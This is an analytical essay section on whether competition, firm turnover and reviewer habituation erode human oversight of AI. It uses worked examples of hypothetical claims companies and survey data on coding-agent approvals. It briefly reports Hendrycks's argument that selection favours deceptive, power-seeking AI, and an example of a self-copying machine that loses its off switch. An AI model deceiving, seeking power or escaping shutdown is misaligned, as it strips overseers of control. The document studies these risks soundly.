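In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) extends the equation to firms that use AI agents. He splits the change within firms into parts for people, AI systems and interactions between the two. Oversight could fall inside Alder, for example, if managers send more claims to whichever department checks least, even if no department changes how much it checks.

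### Whether companies evolve

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the same equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* to argue that companies do not evolve as living things do. The effects of selection accumulate only if descendants resemble their ancestors. A gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread, and DNA is copied accurately enough to preserve the gene for that long. Companies seldom have offspring, and a spin-off with a new chief executive may have little in common with its parent. Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt, but he compares them to stars that burn out early. We see fewer of these stars because they don't last, but new stars do not inherit the traits that made other stars last longer.

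This is a good argument against expecting selection to design complicated companies, but it is weaker against the claim about oversight, because employing reviewers is a simple practice that a firm either has or lacks. A reader of the essay replied that one round of selection can have dramatic results without creating anything complex, and gave the example of self-copying machines, one of which has lost its off switch and soon has more descendants than the rest. Selection against oversight can happen even without descendants, if Alder keeps its reviewers while it loses customers.

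But firms do change their practices, and slow selection has little effect if they change them often. Suppose a tenth of firms get new managers each year, who toss a coin to decide whether to have reviewers. With a 10% handicap and a slope of 0.135, the overseen firms' share would settle at about 47%, because the coin tosses would restore oversight as fast as selection removed it. If most new managers instead decided against reviewers, their decisions would reduce oversight much faster than selection would.

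In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the theory of natural selection to AI systems. Boudry and Friederich summarise and criticise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and new ones inherit features from old ones, which is enough for natural selection in its minimal sense. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies and governments hand over more decisions to the most effective systems. He also expects those systems to be deceptive and to seek power.

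The philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders produced obedient animals by preventing aggressive ones from breeding, and people likewise decide which AI systems to release. Companies also copy ideas from their competitors, so AI systems do not form the separate family lines that natural selection works best on. Both philosophers agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without human control and competed for resources.

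They cite aviation and nuclear power as industries that became safer despite competition, because of customers' preferences, regulation and legal liability. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. These examples are less reassuring for oversight of insurance claims. Passengers bear the risk of a crash, so they have reason to avoid a careless airline. When Birch wrongly refuses a claim, the policyholder suffers, but the insurer chooses which claims company to hire and may care more about the price.

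### When new firms open without reviewers

New firms without human oversight of AI can replace firms that have it even if oversight costs nothing. About 20% of the plants that Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied closed within five years. Suppose firms close at that rate whether or not they have oversight, and new firms without it take over all the sales of those that close. The firms with oversight then keep 80% of their market share every five years. If they start with 50% of the market, their share after *t* years is 50% × 0.8^(*t*/5), which falls to 10% after about 36 years.

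At a slope of 0.135, a 10% handicap without such turnover took 163 years to do the same. Combining the handicap with the turnover shortens the 36 years only to about 29, so in this example the new firms matter much more than the cost of oversight.

The calculation assumes that firms that close are as large as the others. They are usually smaller, which slows the decline. For example, the apps that disappeared from Google's store had accounted for only 3.3% of use. The next table shows how the result depends on this and other assumptions.

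| Assumption | Years for overseen firms to fall from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|
| Closing firms are of average size | 36 |
| Closing firms are half the average size | 76 |
| Closing firms are a quarter of the average size | 157 |
| Average size, but one new firm in 20 has reviewers | 49 |
| No firm closes, and new firms without reviewers add 20% a year to the market | 9 |

The last row could easily describe new AI services, where most of the eventual suppliers may not exist yet.

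The assumption that no new firm has reviewers is extreme. Some start-ups would probably hire reviewers to attract cautious customers. If one new firm in ten did so, the overseen share would approach 10% but never reach it.

### How quickly people stop checking

Existing firms can drop oversight much faster than new firms can replace them. Dosi and colleagues found that in manufacturing, change within firms contributed far more to productivity growth than selection among firms did. For AI, the best evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, often after asking for permission.

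Programmers have adopted these agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used them and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. If the two samples are comparable, the log odds of using an agent rose by about 1.2 in roughly a year. Outside medicines and ride-hailing, the established firms in the earlier cases of low-cost entry lost at most 0.12 in log odds a year.

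People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its Claude Code agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Many had therefore switched from approving each step to watching and intervening.

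Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39% between August and December 2025, from 5.4 to 3.3. With a 10% handicap and a slope of 0.135, selection would take about 61 years to reduce the overseen firms' market share by the same proportion, from 50% to 30.5%. The comparison is loose because the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over those months, so they may have had less to correct.

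Reviewers can also become less careful while their employer's policy stays the same. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects over seven months of 2025. The approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI's code may have improved, which the study could not measure.

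If reviewers' attention fades, the firm keeps paying for review but gets less protection. If Alder's reviewers saved it only 15 cents a claim instead of 30, its handicap would rise from 10% to 11.5%, and its managers would have a better reason to dismiss the reviewers.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to keep people careful. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. The researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, and the gap remained. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful than others about most types of action. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the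 Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described adjusting their scrutiny to their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had.

A supplier can loosen oversight at many firms at once by changing a default setting. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve individual actions. The change took effect a week later for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless a user or administrator had already chosen another setting. An automated check now blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the agent prompts a person for approval only in some cases. Large companies still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default too.

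Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with evidence that human approval had become a formality. Users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of sessions began with the requests switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them stopped it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the commands. The share of testers who stopped the command fell from about 17% when it came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 other requests. The testers had less to lose than real programmers because they were not working on their own projects, but dropping this form of human oversight probably still made users safer.

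The automated check may also have made its users more productive. Among business customers who adopted it, users completed about 25% more code changes. If that meant 25% more useful output per programmer, and programmers' pay was half of a company's costs, a rival that kept manual approval would have costs about 11% higher. The estimate is probably too high, since the most productive programmers may have been the most eager to switch.

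### Companies that brought people back

A firm that abandons human oversight can also restore it more easily than a closed firm can reopen. Ford installed AI quality control with about 900 cameras, but the system missed defects that experienced technicians caught. According to Forkast, Ford rehired between 300 and 350 veteran engineers and then ranked first among mainstream brands in a 2026 study of new-car quality. The payments company Klarna rehired people for customer service after its chief executive said in 2025 that cost-cutting had gone too far. Klarna disputes that this was a reversal.

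Surveys suggest that such cases are common among companies that made cuts. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports a February 2026 poll of 600 human-resources professionals whose organisations had made layoffs in the previous year. Of the organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6% had rehired for more than half of the lost roles, and 32.7% for between a quarter and half. People Matters describes a survey in which more than half of human-resources leaders said AI had needed significantly more human oversight than they expected.

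Many companies never cut staff when they adopted AI. TechSpot cites an October 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced their staff as they adopted AI. In a survey published in April, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had laid off staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027, while 85% were giving their human staff wider responsibilities.

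Most of the rehired people do the work themselves rather than check an AI system, so these figures are only a rough guide to oversight. The companies also had strong reason to reconsider, because they paid for the defects and heard from unhappy customers. Birch would get no such warning about wrongful refusals that policyholders never contest.

### The AI layoff trap

Companies may abandon a practice even when all of them would be better off keeping it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this could happen with layoffs. In its model, firms replace workers with AI even though they can all foresee that the laid-off workers will spend less and every firm in the industry will lose sales.

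In an industry of seven identical firms, replacing a worker who earns $100 with AI that costs $30 saves a firm $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firms share this loss equally, so the one that made the layoff bears only $5 of it.

Each additional task is harder to automate than the last. A firm acting alone keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches $65, which is the $70 saving minus the firm's $5 share of the loss. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 loss and stop when the cost reached $35, which is $70 minus $35. Suppose the cost rises by $1 for each percentage point of its workforce that a firm replaces. Firms acting alone would then replace 65% of their workers, although all seven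 would earn more if they all stopped at 35%.

The gap between the two levels is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, where ℓ is the industry's lost sales per replaced worker, *N* is the number of firms and *k* measures how steeply the cost of integrating AI rises. The gap is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of firms. Better AI can widen it, because each firm also hopes to take customers by producing more than its rivals, and these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

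A voluntary agreement does not solve the problem, because each firm earns more by replacing 65% of its workers whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each replaced worker equal to the resulting loss to other firms, which is $30 in this example. They have no data showing that firms are already in this trap. Its distinctive sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and they wrote in March 2026 that displacement had not reached the necessary scale.

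Reviewers' lost wages would hardly affect the demand for claims handling, but a firm that drops oversight can harm its whole industry in other ways. Suppose dropping reviewers saves a claims company $1 a claim but causes scandals that make insurers distrust every claims company, costing the industry $1.50 a claim. With seven equal companies, each bears about 21 cents of the harm it causes, so each drops its reviewers. Once all have done so, each is 50 cents a claim worse off.

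The incentive to drop reviewers would be weaker if customers punished the company that caused a scandal more than they punished its rivals, and stronger if the harm fell on policyholders or the public. In the second case, a monopolist could ignore the harm too, so having fewer competitors would not help the way it does in the model.

### Fear of losing customers

Alder has a strong reason to drop its reviewers even before any customer leaves, because doing so would double its profit to $2 million a year. If it keeps them, at a slope of 0.135, it would lose fewer than 7,000 claims and less than $7,000 in profit in the first year. If its owners have already turned down an extra $1 million a year, they are unlikely to drop the reviewers over such a small loss.

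Alder's managers may abandon oversight because they fear a much larger loss. If Birch cut its price to $10.50 and Alder had to match it, Alder would lose $500,000 a year. The managers could worry about this even if Birch never cut its price. Some executives already expect their competitors to change quickly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas quote Jack Dorsey, whose payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

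Alder could instead wait for the price cut before dismissing its reviewers. Waiting would be reasonable if customers leave slowly, but dangerous if they leave quickly and do not return, as happened to LIFFE, or if a company needs a year to reorganise its work around unreviewed AI. Managers who do not know which kind of market they are in may drop their reviewers as a precaution. Their firms then have lower costs and can afford to cut prices, which gives firms that still have reviewers more reason to drop them too.

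If 30% of overseen firms dropped their reviewers each year and none brought them back, the overseen share would fall from 50% to 10% in about four and a half years, even if no customer switched firms. If 10% of the firms without reviewers also hired some each year, as Ford rehired its engineers, the share would instead settle at 25%.
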